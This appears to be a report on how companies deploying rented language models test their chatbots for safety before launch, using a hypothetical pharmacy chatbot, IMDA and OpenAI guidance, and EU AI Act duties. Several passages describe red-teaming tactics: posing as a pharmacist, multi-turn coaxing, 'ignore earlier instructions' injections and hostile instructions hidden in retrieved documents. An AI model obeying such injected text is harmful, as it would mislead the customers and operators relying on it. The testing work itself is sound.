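# Safety testing by operators of their own AI applications before launch

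## What operators configure and what a pre-launch test measures

Most of the chatbots and AI agents on the websites of shops, banks and public agencies run on a language model that another company trained. The organization behind the website rents the model, writes instructions for it, connects it to documents and software, and offers the result to its customers. Pre-launch safety testing checks whether the application does things it should not, such as giving dangerous advice, leaking private data, abusing people or taking actions nobody approved. Researchers have given this less attention than the testing of models on their own. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) sets out to fill this gap, drawing on the authors' work on chatbots at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency.

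### The parties

The model developer trains the language model. A cloud platform often sits between the developer and its customers. It hosts models from several developers, charges for them by the request, and sells filters and testing tools. The operator configures a model into an application, and the user talks to it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses nearly the same division: Anthropic, the operators who build on its API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model), and the end users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "developer" to mean someone who builds on OpenAI's models, which causes confusion because this report calls that person an operator.

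Operators range from a bank with a compliance department and a security team to a single person who creates a custom chatbot in less than a day by filling in a form. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes case studies of an airport's customer-service chatbot, an airline's search assistant, a start-up that drafts carbon reports for hotels, and a WhatsApp scam-checking service run by volunteers.

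### The layers an operator sets

A hypothetical pharmacy chain that wants a chatbot for its website illustrates how the layers differ. The chatbot may discuss opening hours and stock but not dosage, because the chain wants a pharmacist to answer those questions.

| Layer | What the operator decides | In the pharmacy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model and version, and settings such as temperature (how much the wording varies from run to run) | A mid-priced model from a cloud platform |
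| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages | The policy on hours, stock and dosage |
| Documents | The store from which retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches passages for the model to answer from | Branch list and product catalogue |
| Tools | Software that the model can call | A live stock lookup |
| Guardrails | Separate filters that block or change inputs or outputs | An output filter that looks for doses |
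| Interface | Who can reach the application, and with what warnings | Open to anyone, no login |

The system prompt carries most of the operator's intentions, and most of what it holds is mundane. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts from commercial AI products, found mainly operational specification in them, with much less text about values or refusals. The pharmacy's version might run as follows:

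> Answer questions about opening hours, branch locations and whether a product is in stock. Never state, confirm, compare or calculate how much of a medicine anyone should take, or how often. For such questions, give the number of the nearest branch pharmacist. The strength printed on a package counts as stock information. If a user describes an overdose or a severe reaction, give the emergency number first.

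The last two sentences are there because of testing. A customer who asks for the 200 mg tablets is asking about stock, and without a sentence saying so, two people grading the same reply would disagree about whether it broke the ban on dosage advice. A chatbot that only refuses politely when someone reports an overdose has followed that ban but hasn't helped the person.

### Why the developer's tests do not settle the matter

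Model developers test their models too, but the pharmacy still needs its own tests because the developer doesn't know the pharmacy's rule. A general assistant should answer a sensible question about ibuprofen, so the developer would count a correct and careful answer as a success, while the pharmacy would count it as a failure because it breaks the rule.

Developers also design models to change their behavior when instructed. OpenAI separates hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults such as tone, depth, format and even point of view, which they can. It adds that the Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that no training process can cover all the rare situations that arise in real use. A developer's results presumably carry over best where the hard rules apply, as with bomb-making, and worst where the operator has changed something.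 IMDA similarly treats the developer's results as one of several clues to how likely a risk is.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight families of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, on requests from three public test sets. The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. They had a smaller and less consistent effect on whether a model could tell a safe request from an unsafe one. Clearer prompts produced more refusals without reliably making those refusals more accurate. A stricter instruction about dosage may well reduce the number of dosage answers the pharmacy's chatbot gives, but it may also make the chatbot refuse harmless questions, such as whether the cough syrup is in stock.

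A model does not necessarily follow a rule in its prompt. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports how different kinds of instruction changed the internal computation of 17 models. Instructions about persona and format changed the intermediate layers deeply, while safety instructions barely changed them. Deeper internal changes tended to go with larger changes in behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.76). The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the bigger models that many operators rent, but it is still a good reason to check whether a model follows its safety instructions. Other parts of the application also affect safety. Goh and colleagues cite work in which adding document retrieval made models less safe.

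### Four choices that make a test

Whoever tests the pharmacy chatbot has to choose a risk, a set of test inputs, an evaluator, and a metric with a pass threshold.

An application's risks depend on what it is used for. Goh and colleagues exempt a chatbot that teaches biology from their tests on medical advice, since it is supposed to discuss medical content. For the pharmacy, the main risk is that a customer relies on the chatbot's answer and takes the wrong dose of a medicine. A second risk is over-refusal, meaning that the chatbot refuses to answer the questions it was built for.

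The pharmacy then needs three kinds of input:

- Permitted questions, 200 of them, about hours and stock. Some should mention a package strength or a medicine with an alarming name, because those are where over-refusal is likely to show.
- Plain dosage questions, 300 of them, in good faith and in the words customers use. A parent wants to know how much syrup to give a small child; somebody has missed a tablet and wonders whether to double the next one.
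- Adversarial attempts, 100 of them, in which the tester works to get a dose out of the chatbot. The tester may claim to be a pharmacist, wrap the question in a story, or approach it over several harmless-looking turns.

The evaluator decides whether each reply broke the policy. A simple rule that searches for a number followed by "mg" is free to run but will miss "two now and two at bedtime". Off-the-shelf safety classifiers look for content such as hate and violence, so they won't flag a correct dose of paracetamol. Goh and colleagues describe the same problem with a refund chatbot whose operator doesn't want it to discuss self-harm. A kind and sensible reply on the subject passes the classifier but breaks the operator's rule. The remaining options are an LLM judge (a second language model that checks the reply against the written policy) or a person. IMDA advises using both, with experts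 checking a sample of the automated verdicts.

IMDA recommends setting the pass mark before the test, so that nobody moves it after seeing the score, and documenting the evidence for any later change. It also recommends "hard gates" for severe or irreversible harm, where a single failure fails the whole test. Litmus, the testing service that GovTech runs for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, which operators can adjust. The reasoning for allowing some unsafe responses is that most users mean no harm and no application withstands every inventive attacker, though a single piece of harmful specialised advice still warrants investigation whatever the overall score.

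The pharmacy could use the same pattern. It would block the launch if the chatbot gave a dose in response to any of the 300 plain questions, because a parent asking one doesn't know there is a rule to get around. At most 5 of the 100 adversarial attempts could succeed, and someone would read each success. The chatbot would also have to properly answer at least 190 of the 200 permitted questions, since one that refused everything would otherwise pass.

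### Kinds of test

The three sets above form a use-case test set, which consists of fixed inputs that the operator writes from its own policy. A public benchmark also has fixed inputs and a fixed way of scoring, but it is written for general use, so scores can be compared across applications. For the same reason, the pharmacy's application could score very well on a benchmark that covers hate speech and weapons but not medicine.

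Red teaming is a search. The tester reads each reply, changes tack and tries again, playing an adversary or just a careless customer, and software can do the same automatically. This finds failures that nobody thought to put in a fixed list, especially those that take several turns to appear. Simulation of ordinary users also produces live conversations, but the simulated customers want what real customers want, and no one is hunting for a weakness. (IMDA files some of this under red teaming too, as its benign form. Usage is not settled.)

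A red team that extracts a dose on its fortieth try has proved that the failure exists, so the operator can fix it, but it has not measured how often customers will encounter it. Estimating that rate requires inputs that resemble what customers type. A use-case test set or a simulation can supply them if its makers took care to make them realistic.

### Attack success rate

For adversarial tests the usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR):

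$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{attempts that the evaluator scores as producing a forbidden result}}{\text{all attempts}}$$

If four of the pharmacy's 100 attempts succeed, the attack success rate (ASR) is 4%. Some tools instead report the share of attempts that failed, here 96%, as a safety score.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attack success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. An attempt may be a single message, or it may be a goal that the tester pursues with many messages. Suppose the pharmacy's 100 attempts cover 20 medicines with five phrasings each, and the four successes fall on four different medicines. The ASR is then 4% per message and 20% per medicine. Both figures are correct, so a report that gives only one is of little use unless it says which.

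Repeated tries widen the gap much further. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 1% and *k* = 392, that is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a published comparison in which one attack method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the other had one. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%, but the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, they sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts without disguise, drew 50 responses to each at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of the prompts.

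An operator should pick the rate that matches its interface. The pharmacy chatbot has no login, so a determined person can keep trying for hours. The rate per goal after many tries fits that person, while the rate per message fits someone who tries once and gives up.

The prompts can also be unsuitable for the test. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had classed as breaking OpenAI's rules on political activity. One clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. Answering a prompt that breaks no rules is not a failure, but it still raises the model's ASR. Grading errors also affect the numerator. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), changing only the judge's prompt moved one model's harmful-response rate between 13.3% and 37.5%.

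### What a clean result means

If the pharmacy's chatbot gives no dose in response to any of the 300 plain dosage questions, it passes the hard gate, but its true failure rate might still be above zero.

If every conversation fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

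$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the bound is about 1%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A chatbot that gives out a dose in 1% of such conversations would still pass this test about one time in twenty.

If the chain is large and its chatbot gets 100,000 similar conversations a month, a one percent failure rate would mean about 1,000 failures a month. The clean test is compatible with any number from zero up to that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies query volume by failure probability, and presents this as a first approximation that leaves out correlated and adversarial behaviour. The 300 test questions were all about dosage, so the calculation should count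 only conversations about dosage. If only one conversation in fifty concerns a dose, 100,000 conversations contain 2,000 that count, and the ceiling falls to about 20 failures a month.

Tighter bounds require many more test cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) reports that a 0.1% limit at the same confidence requires about 2,995 cases without an error. The 30 to 50 prompts that IMDA suggests as a minimum for a narrow topic leave a bound of roughly 6% to 10% even when every reply is clean. IMDA also underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It suggests roughly 10,000 to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but that many independent prompts would catch such a failure only about 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

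Medical researchers have long faced this problem. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Eypasch and colleagues argued in 1995 for reporting upper bounds on complications that have not yet occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on drug safety, raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thoroughly did the researchers look for harm, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? The first question also matters for chatbots. If the evaluator notices only half of the doses that slip out, the pharmacy's 1% becomes 2%.

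It is harder to meet the condition that the tests be independent draws from the conversations the chatbot will have. Running thirty questions ten times each does not produce 300 independent draws. Goh and colleagues built 33,600 test prompts by applying attack templates to 1,600 basic ones, and the 21 versions of each question will tend to pass or fail together. Their method is still a sensible way to look for weaknesses, and they claim no statistical bound from it. Making the tests resemble real conversations is harder still, because an application that has not launched has no users to sample from. The pharmacy can draw on old web chats with its staff, though people may well ask a machine things they would not ask a pharmacist. The condition does not hold at all for an attacker, who picks whichever input works.

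The calculation assumes that the pharmacy settled on 300 questions in advance. If it keeps testing and patching until it gets a clean run of 300, the bound no longer holds, and patching against the same 300 questions mostly shows that the chatbot can now handle those. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a procedure for testers who want to look at the results as they go. It bounds a different quantity, the probability that the next session brings a kind of failure the testers have not yet seen, and this bound stays valid however often they check it. The procedure still needs inputs drawn independently from real use, or a known relation between the test inputs and real use. Li and colleagues tried it on synthetic data and records of coding agents, not on customer chatbots.

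Any such bound applies only to the configuration the pharmacy tested. If the pharmacy replaces the model, rewrites the system prompt or connects a new tool, its customers use a different application from the one that produced the 300 clean conversations.

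## What model developers and public bodies tell operators to test

Operators looking for instructions on testing will probably start with the company that supplies their model. OpenAI publishes guides for programmers, usage policies and contract terms. Nearly all its advice on testing is in the guides, which operators don't have to follow. The policies and contract terms are binding, but they mostly restrict uses and assign responsibility.

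### OpenAI's advice

In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI recommends "red-teaming" an application with both representative inputs and inputs typical of someone trying to break it. The tester should check whether the application wanders off topic and whether a user can redirect it by prompt injection, for instance by telling it to ignore its earlier instructions. For the pharmacy, this means testing both plain dosage questions and adversarial attempts, but the guidance doesn't specify how many of each to write or how many failures to accept.

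Much of the same guide covers ways to reduce how much an operator has to test. OpenAI suggests limiting how much users can type, offering a menu in place of free text, and returning an existing support article instead of a newly written answer. The pharmacy could answer every dosage question with a fixed page that gives the pharmacist's number. It would then mainly need to test whether the chatbot recognizes such questions.

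OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends adversarial testing before deployment to complement "evals", which are repeatable tests of whether a system behaves as intended. It refers operators to Promptfoo, an open-source testing framework, to run the tests, and offers enterprise customers a managed service. In June 2026, OpenAI published a guide to moving from its own product, OpenAI Evals, to Promptfoo.

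OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* gives numerical targets in an example about answering questions from documents: a context recall of at least 0.85 (the share of the needed passages that the search step finds), a context precision above 0.7 (the share of the passages found that are relevant) and positive ratings for at least 70% of answers. These targets measure quality, not whether a reply breaks a rule, so an application could meet all three and still give out doses when its rules forbid it.

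OpenAI acknowledges that for evals built around one organization's product, "definitive processes have yet to emerge". When it published model policies on teen safety for operators to adapt, it also argued that operators are best placed to understand the risks of their own products. That is fair, but it leaves the hardest part of testing to operators, who may have the least experience with it.

### What the contracts require

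The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that takes effect on 20 November 2026 does not require operators to test an application before launch, but it does impose stricter conditions on some uses.

| Application | Requirement | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Red-team it with ordinary and hostile inputs | Advice ("We recommend") |
| Any | Evaluate whether outputs are accurate and suit the use | Contract ("solely responsible") |
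| Tailored advice that requires a license | Appropriate involvement of a licensed professional | Condition of use ("cannot") |
| High-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, housing, employment and credit | Human review | Condition of use ("don't allow") |
| Services for people under 18 | "Reasonable steps" to keep content safe and age-appropriate | Condition of use ("must"), with a right to audit |

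OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating output for its own use case, with human review "as appropriate". This clause is the closest these texts come to a general duty to test, but it specifies no method or deadline, so its main effect is to establish who is responsible for bad output. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also makes the customer responsible for what people do through its application.

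The condition on licensed advice could apply to the pharmacy, because its chatbot may well be giving tailored advice that requires a license if it works out a dose for a particular child. A failure on the hard gate would then breach the supplier's terms as well as the pharmacy's own policy.

OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* lists four examples of reasonable steps for services to minors: disclosures about AI, content filters, monitoring with a route for escalating risky conversations, and age checks where appropriate. The list is open-ended but does not include pre-launch testing. Operators facing an audit would presumably still want test records, because OpenAI may warn or suspend customers who "fail to demonstrate compliance". In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks teams of every size to consider "from the earliest possible stage" how people could misuse a product, especially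 one with messaging, uploads or image editing. This is also advice, and it is more about assessing risk than testing.

### Who checks

OpenAI used to review applications before they launched. The changelog of its usage policies records an "App Review" process in March 2022. From October, developers who complied with the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. In November, OpenAI also dropped registration and said it would monitor for violations automatically and manually. Platforms that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models still need its prior approval, but a business does not need approval just because its product uses a model.

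According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organization that repeatedly hits a high threshold gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organization's access to the model. This monitoring can catch an application that people use for something dangerous, but it would probably miss a pharmacy chatbot that gives the wrong dose of cough syrup, because the request looks like any other question about medicine. OpenAI also can't learn from this monitoring whether the pharmacy tested its chatbot.

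Monitoring can also get in the way of testing. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" without defining either, though it encourages operators in its guides to attack their own applications. The sensible reading is that an operator may test what it owns, and OpenAI limits its red-teaming service to assets the customer owns or is authorized to test. But testing the pharmacy's chatbot also sends hostile prompts to OpenAI's model, and a classifier may not be able to distinguish the test from a real attack.

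OpenRouter, a platform through which customers reach models from several providers, warns in *Red Teaming* that unapproved red teaming may get a customer banned from the provider or from the whole platform, and it asks customers to get approval first. An operator that follows a developer's advice to red-team without this approval could therefore lose access under the platform's rules.

### Other developers

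Anthropic attaches similar conditions to professional advice. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, compares OpenAI's rule on licensed advice with revisions that Anthropic announced in August 2025, and finds that both emphasize human oversight. Oversight differs from pre-launch testing. A pharmacist who reads each reply can stop a bad one, but without a test, the operator doesn't know before launch how many bad replies to expect.

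Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supply or support testing material. IMDA refers operators to Meta's CyberSecEval 4 for prompt injection and to Microsoft's BIPIA benchmark for hostile instructions hidden in outside content. It also refers them to Amazon and Microsoft services that check whether source documents support an answer. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft are also premier members of the foundation behind Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit.

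Meta has gone further with at least one operator, CREX, the start-up that drafts carbon reports for hotels. CREX had not known where to begin. It joined Meta's incubator program and worked out what to test with guidance from IMDA and Deloitte. It chose wrong emissions figures as the primary risk, and added leaks of client data and attempts to trick the system into reporting zero emissions. Such help is valuable to an operator that has already decided to test, but it creates no obligation, and each operator still has to read the terms of the model it rents.

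### Singapore's Starter Kit

The Starter Kit gives operators a much fuller procedure than OpenAI's guides. IMDA based version 1.0 (January 2026) partly on a pilot in which more than 30 companies helped test real applications, and it consulted over 60 companies on the text. The kit covers applications that generate text, such as question-answering and summarizing tools. IMDA intends it for use after the guardrails are in place and before the application has users.

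The procedure has three steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks, decide how much to test, and set the pass marks.
2. Test the application's outputs, and then its components.
3. Assess the results against the pass marks, and decide whether to launch or to fix and retest.

For the first step, IMDA suggests listing the common ways people will use the application, checking which of five risks apply to each, and asking whether a failure would matter. An operator can start from a comprehensive risk framework and cut it down, which gives more comfort in high-stakes uses. It can also start from what worries the business and the people affected, which is faster, but it may have to justify its choices later. Failures are more severe if the users are vulnerable, the application is open to the public, or it connects to other systems. They are more likely if the application acts without human oversight,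 accepts open-ended input, or uses a model that has been fine-tuned (trained further for a special purpose), since fine-tuning can weaken the model's safeguards.

| Risk | Output tests | Components to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Accuracy within the application's subject; refusal or a fallback reply outside it | Document retrieval |
| Bias in decision making | Comparing results across groups; changing one attribute, such as gender, and seeing whether the decision changes | Model, system prompt, input filters |
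| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how often, and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What kinds of data leak, how often, and how easily; whether the application refuses too much | Filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Resistance to attacks typed by the user and to attacks hidden in outside content | Filters, system prompt |

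Output tests come first because they treat the application as a black box and show what a user would see. Component tests then help to locate the cause of any failure. The tester can examine one part alone, or remove it and see how the application behaves without it. If a chatbot that answers from documents gets something wrong, the tester checks whether the search step found the right passage, and then whether the reply relied on it. IMDA recommends some component testing even when the outputs look fine, since an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the right answer by luck, and may fail the next time.

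In the filter procedure, the tester collects the inputs that the filter misjudged and looks up the score it gave each one. If an attack scored just under the blocking threshold, lowering the threshold may be enough, although that will also block more harmless questions. If the filter did not recognize the attack at all, it needs new patterns or a second layer.

The minimum of 30 to 50 prompts applies to a narrow topic, and IMDA suggests 100 to 200 for a wider one. Applications with higher stakes need more topics, more edge cases and repeated runs, and the worst run matters as well as the average. A team short of money can run the full set once and repeat only the prompts that produced borderline replies. IMDA recommends a small test even for risks that seem immaterial.

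It also suggests red teaming as an alternative for organizations that lack the resources to build a test set. Red teaming alone is an incomplete substitute, because it would not produce a failure rate to compare with a percentage pass mark.

### Where to put the pass mark

IMDA says no universal baseline can apply to all applications. A medical diagnosis tool needs a different level of accuracy from a general enquiry desk, so each organization must set its own baseline. Apart from hard gates, IMDA suggests comparing the application's results with those of the people who did the job before, similar applications on the market, the underlying model, the previous version of the application, or a quick trial on a sample of the test set.

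Comparison with human staff is a good basis for a standard if records exist, and the pharmacy could grade its old web chats by the same rules. Comparison with the underlying model suits tests on hate speech or weapons, where the operator wants at least the safety it paid for. It is useless for the dosage rule, which the model on its own was never meant to follow. A quick trial is the riskiest basis, because the team may set the standard to fit what the chatbot already does. For example, it might see the chatbot fail 8% of the sample and then decide that 10% is tolerable.

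IMDA warns that an application with 99% accuracy may have critical failures in the other 1%, so someone has to read the failures even when the application passes. The operator may then tighten the pass mark, or relax it if the failures are minor or another safeguard deals with them. Reading the failures also reveals faulty tests, such as when a very low score was caused by the LLM judge's errors.

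In the first step, the pharmacy would rule out bias in decision making, since its chatbot makes no decisions about people. Wrong opening hours would count as an inaccuracy. Stating a dose would count as undesirable content, because IMDA's definition includes breaches of the operator's own policy. Adversarial prompts matter because anyone can use the chatbot without logging in. The pharmacy would run only a small test for data leakage unless it connects customer records. The 600 inputs described earlier would serve as the output test. If the chatbot stated a dose during that test, the component tests might show that the product catalogue contains dosage text copied from package leaflets, that the search step retrieved it, and that the output filter, which looks for "mg", missed "two tablets at bedtime". The pharmacy would then have two faults to fix, both of which might have stayed hidden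 if it had only reworded the system prompt.

### NIST and OWASP

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes two documents that inform much of this guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework and a companion profile for generative AI. IMDA aligned its kit with both, particularly with the first two parts of the Measure function, which cover choosing metrics and evaluating the system. IMDA also recommends that operators read the framework when narrowing down their risks. An organization can use NIST's framework to decide what it must measure and who is accountable, then use the kit for the prompts, evaluators and pass marks.

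OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains a Top 10 of security risks in applications built on language models. IMDA links to it as a resource on attacks in its material on adversarial prompts. The pharmacy can learn from the list what an attacker may try, but not how many attempts to make in its own tests or how many successes to tolerate.

IMDA uses "red teaming" for attacks on an application's content and distinguishes this from cybersecurity red teaming, which covers the wider technical system. Both are relevant to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the application reads. To test for this, IMDA has testers plant harmless-looking documents containing hostile instructions, ask ordinary questions that lead the application to read them, and check whether it obeys the instructions or treats them as data. IMDA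 says these tests should inform an operator's cybersecurity testing but do not replace it.

### How specific the guidance is

The Starter Kit is the only one of these texts that a team with no experience could use to write a complete test plan. It gives sample sizes and procedures and compares ways of scoring replies. OpenAI gives example targets for document search and user ratings, but otherwise mostly tells operators to test and points them to tools.

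IMDA presents the kit's sample sizes only as good practice and says there is "no 'magic number'". Fewer ready-made test sets are available than the kit's table of recommended benchmarks suggests. In January 2026, those covering Singapore's facts, its law and locally undesirable content were still in development. IMDA recommends no test sets for bias or data leakage, because those tests depend too much on the particular application. Operators with the most unusual rules, who most need help, therefore have to write most of their tests themselves. IMDA encourages them to involve subject experts, which for the pharmacy means a pharmacist.

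The largest gap in this guidance is the testing of agents, which can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. Testing an agent's wording will not show whether it took the right action. IMDA leaves test methods for agents to later versions of the kit and refers operators to separate frameworks on governing and securing agents. A pharmacy that let its chatbot reserve medicines would have to work out for itself much of how to test this.

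### When to test again

IMDA describes pre-launch results as a snapshot and recommends testing again on three occasions. At scheduled reviews, a small subset of the original prompts is enough unless much has changed. If user feedback reveals topics that the test set missed, the operator should expand the set. After a significant change to the application, the operator should repeat the original tests. Significant changes include new features, a different language model, an edited system prompt and new integrations, which would include a new tool.

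According to IMDA, a team that edits the system prompt to fix a failure against adversarial attacks should rerun the full test set, because the fix can cause problems elsewhere. For instance, if the pharmacy makes its dosage rule firmer, it should also rerun the 200 permitted questions.

The list does not distinguish between a model the operator chose to replace and one its developer retired, and the change is the same for the customer either way. Operators serving minors may have to retest more often than others, because OpenAI advises them to use its most current flagship models and each change of model calls for a new round of tests.

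New documents are easier to overlook. IMDA covers them under scheduled reviews, not among the significant changes, and advises more frequent reviews and updates if safety depends on current information. But a pharmacy may update its catalogue every night, and a single new leaflet can give the chatbot access to a dose. OpenAI's simpler rule is to run evals "on every change" and keep adding cases over time. If the pharmacy counts a catalogue update as a change, it could run the 300 plain dosage questions automatically each night and have a person check only the replies that seem to contain a dose.

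## What the law requires deployers to test or assess

IMDA and OpenAI can advise an operator to test, but only a legislature or a regulator can make testing a legal duty. Few laws do so for customer chatbots, although several impose duties that are easy to mistake for one:

- Testing before use means running the application and counting its failures, as the pharmacy does with its 600 inputs.
- A written impact assessment describes who might be harmed and what the organization will do about it. The pharmacy's compliance officer could write one without ever opening the chatbot.
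- Monitoring starts after launch, so it catches a wrong dose only once a customer has received it.
- Disclosure means telling customers that they are talking to a machine. A chatbot can carry a clear label and still give out doses.

### The EU's testing rule

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

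The current text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires high-risk systems to be tested before anyone sells them or puts them into service. The provider, roughly the company that makes the system, must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the system's purpose. This requirement is similar to IMDA's advice on setting pass marks, but it is binding. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse and any likely harm to people under 18.

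The article gives no sample size and no maximum failure rate. It requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", and the provider makes that judgment first. A provider with 300 clean test conversations could argue that a 1% bound on the failure rate is good enough for a tool that sorts job applications, and a regulator could disagree. Technical standards should eventually define acceptable risk more precisely, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives their delay as one reason for amending the Act.

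The Omnibus also postponed the duty. The dates in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text.

| Article | Kind of duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Testing before use | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Oversight, monitoring, logs and notices | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
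| 27 | Written assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Some deployers of Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| 50 | Disclosure, and marking of AI-generated content | Providers and deployers of certain systems, high-risk or not | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for the marking of content by older systems |

The rules don't apply to high-risk systems already in use on the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that launches a hiring chatbot in November 2027 might never have to test it under Article 9 if it makes no significant change to the design. It is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the related idea of a "substantial modification", according to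 *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

### When an operator is a provider

Because Article 9 binds providers, an operator needs to know whether it is one. The Article 3 definition of a provider, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name or trademark, whether or not users pay. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal and non-professional purposes, according to the definition reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. The same company can be both a provider and a deployer.

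The Act distinguishes a model from a system built on it. A company that rents a model, writes the system prompt, connects its documents and launches the result under its own brand is probably the provider of that chatbot, even though it trained nothing. A company that hires a contractor to do this under the company's brand is probably a provider too, since it "has" the system developed. A company that only subscribes to a vendor's finished chatbot and leaves the vendor's name on it is a deployer. The hardest case is a shop owner who fills in a form on a chatbot-building site, because it is debatable whether that counts as developing a system. The AI Office's forthcoming guidelines also cover responsibilities along the supply chain, so they may settle this.

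For high-risk systems, Article 25 adds three ways in which a deployer or another third party becomes a provider. As the European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out, these are:

1. putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
2. substantially modifying a high-risk system so that it remains high-risk;
3. changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

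The third is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a recruiter subscribes to a general office assistant and writes a few paragraphs of instructions telling it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, so the recruiter takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to test.

The recruiter can then ask the original provider for help. Under the amended Article 25, the provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access "for testing and validation". The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. I expect many providers to do so, which would leave the recruiter having to test the system without a right to this help.

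Paragraph 4 of the same article, which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

### What deployers have to do

A company that only deploys a high-risk system has no general duty to test it before use. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must instead follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. This is the closest Article 26 comes to requiring a check before launch, and it doesn't cover the system's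 outputs.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use an Annex III system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems used in critical infrastructure are exempt. The assessment starts with a description of the process in which the deployer will use the system. The AI Office is to supply a questionnaire, and deployers may reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment. A deployer could complete the form without any test results, though a careful one would want them.

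### The pharmacy under EU law

The pharmacy's chatbot answers questions about opening hours and stock, which is not a high-risk use, so Articles 9, 26 and 27 do not apply to it. The AI Act does not require the pharmacy to test it on dosage questions before launch. The same is true of most customer-service bots. The European Commission (2025) explained that systems outside the regulated categories can go into use "without any requirements". When it drafted the Act, it estimated that these made up 85% of AI systems.

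The pharmacy does have duties under Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). If it is the chatbot's provider, it must make sure customers know they are talking to AI, unless that is obvious. It must also make sure the chatbot's text carries a machine-readable mark. Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for breaching these rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower fines for small companies.

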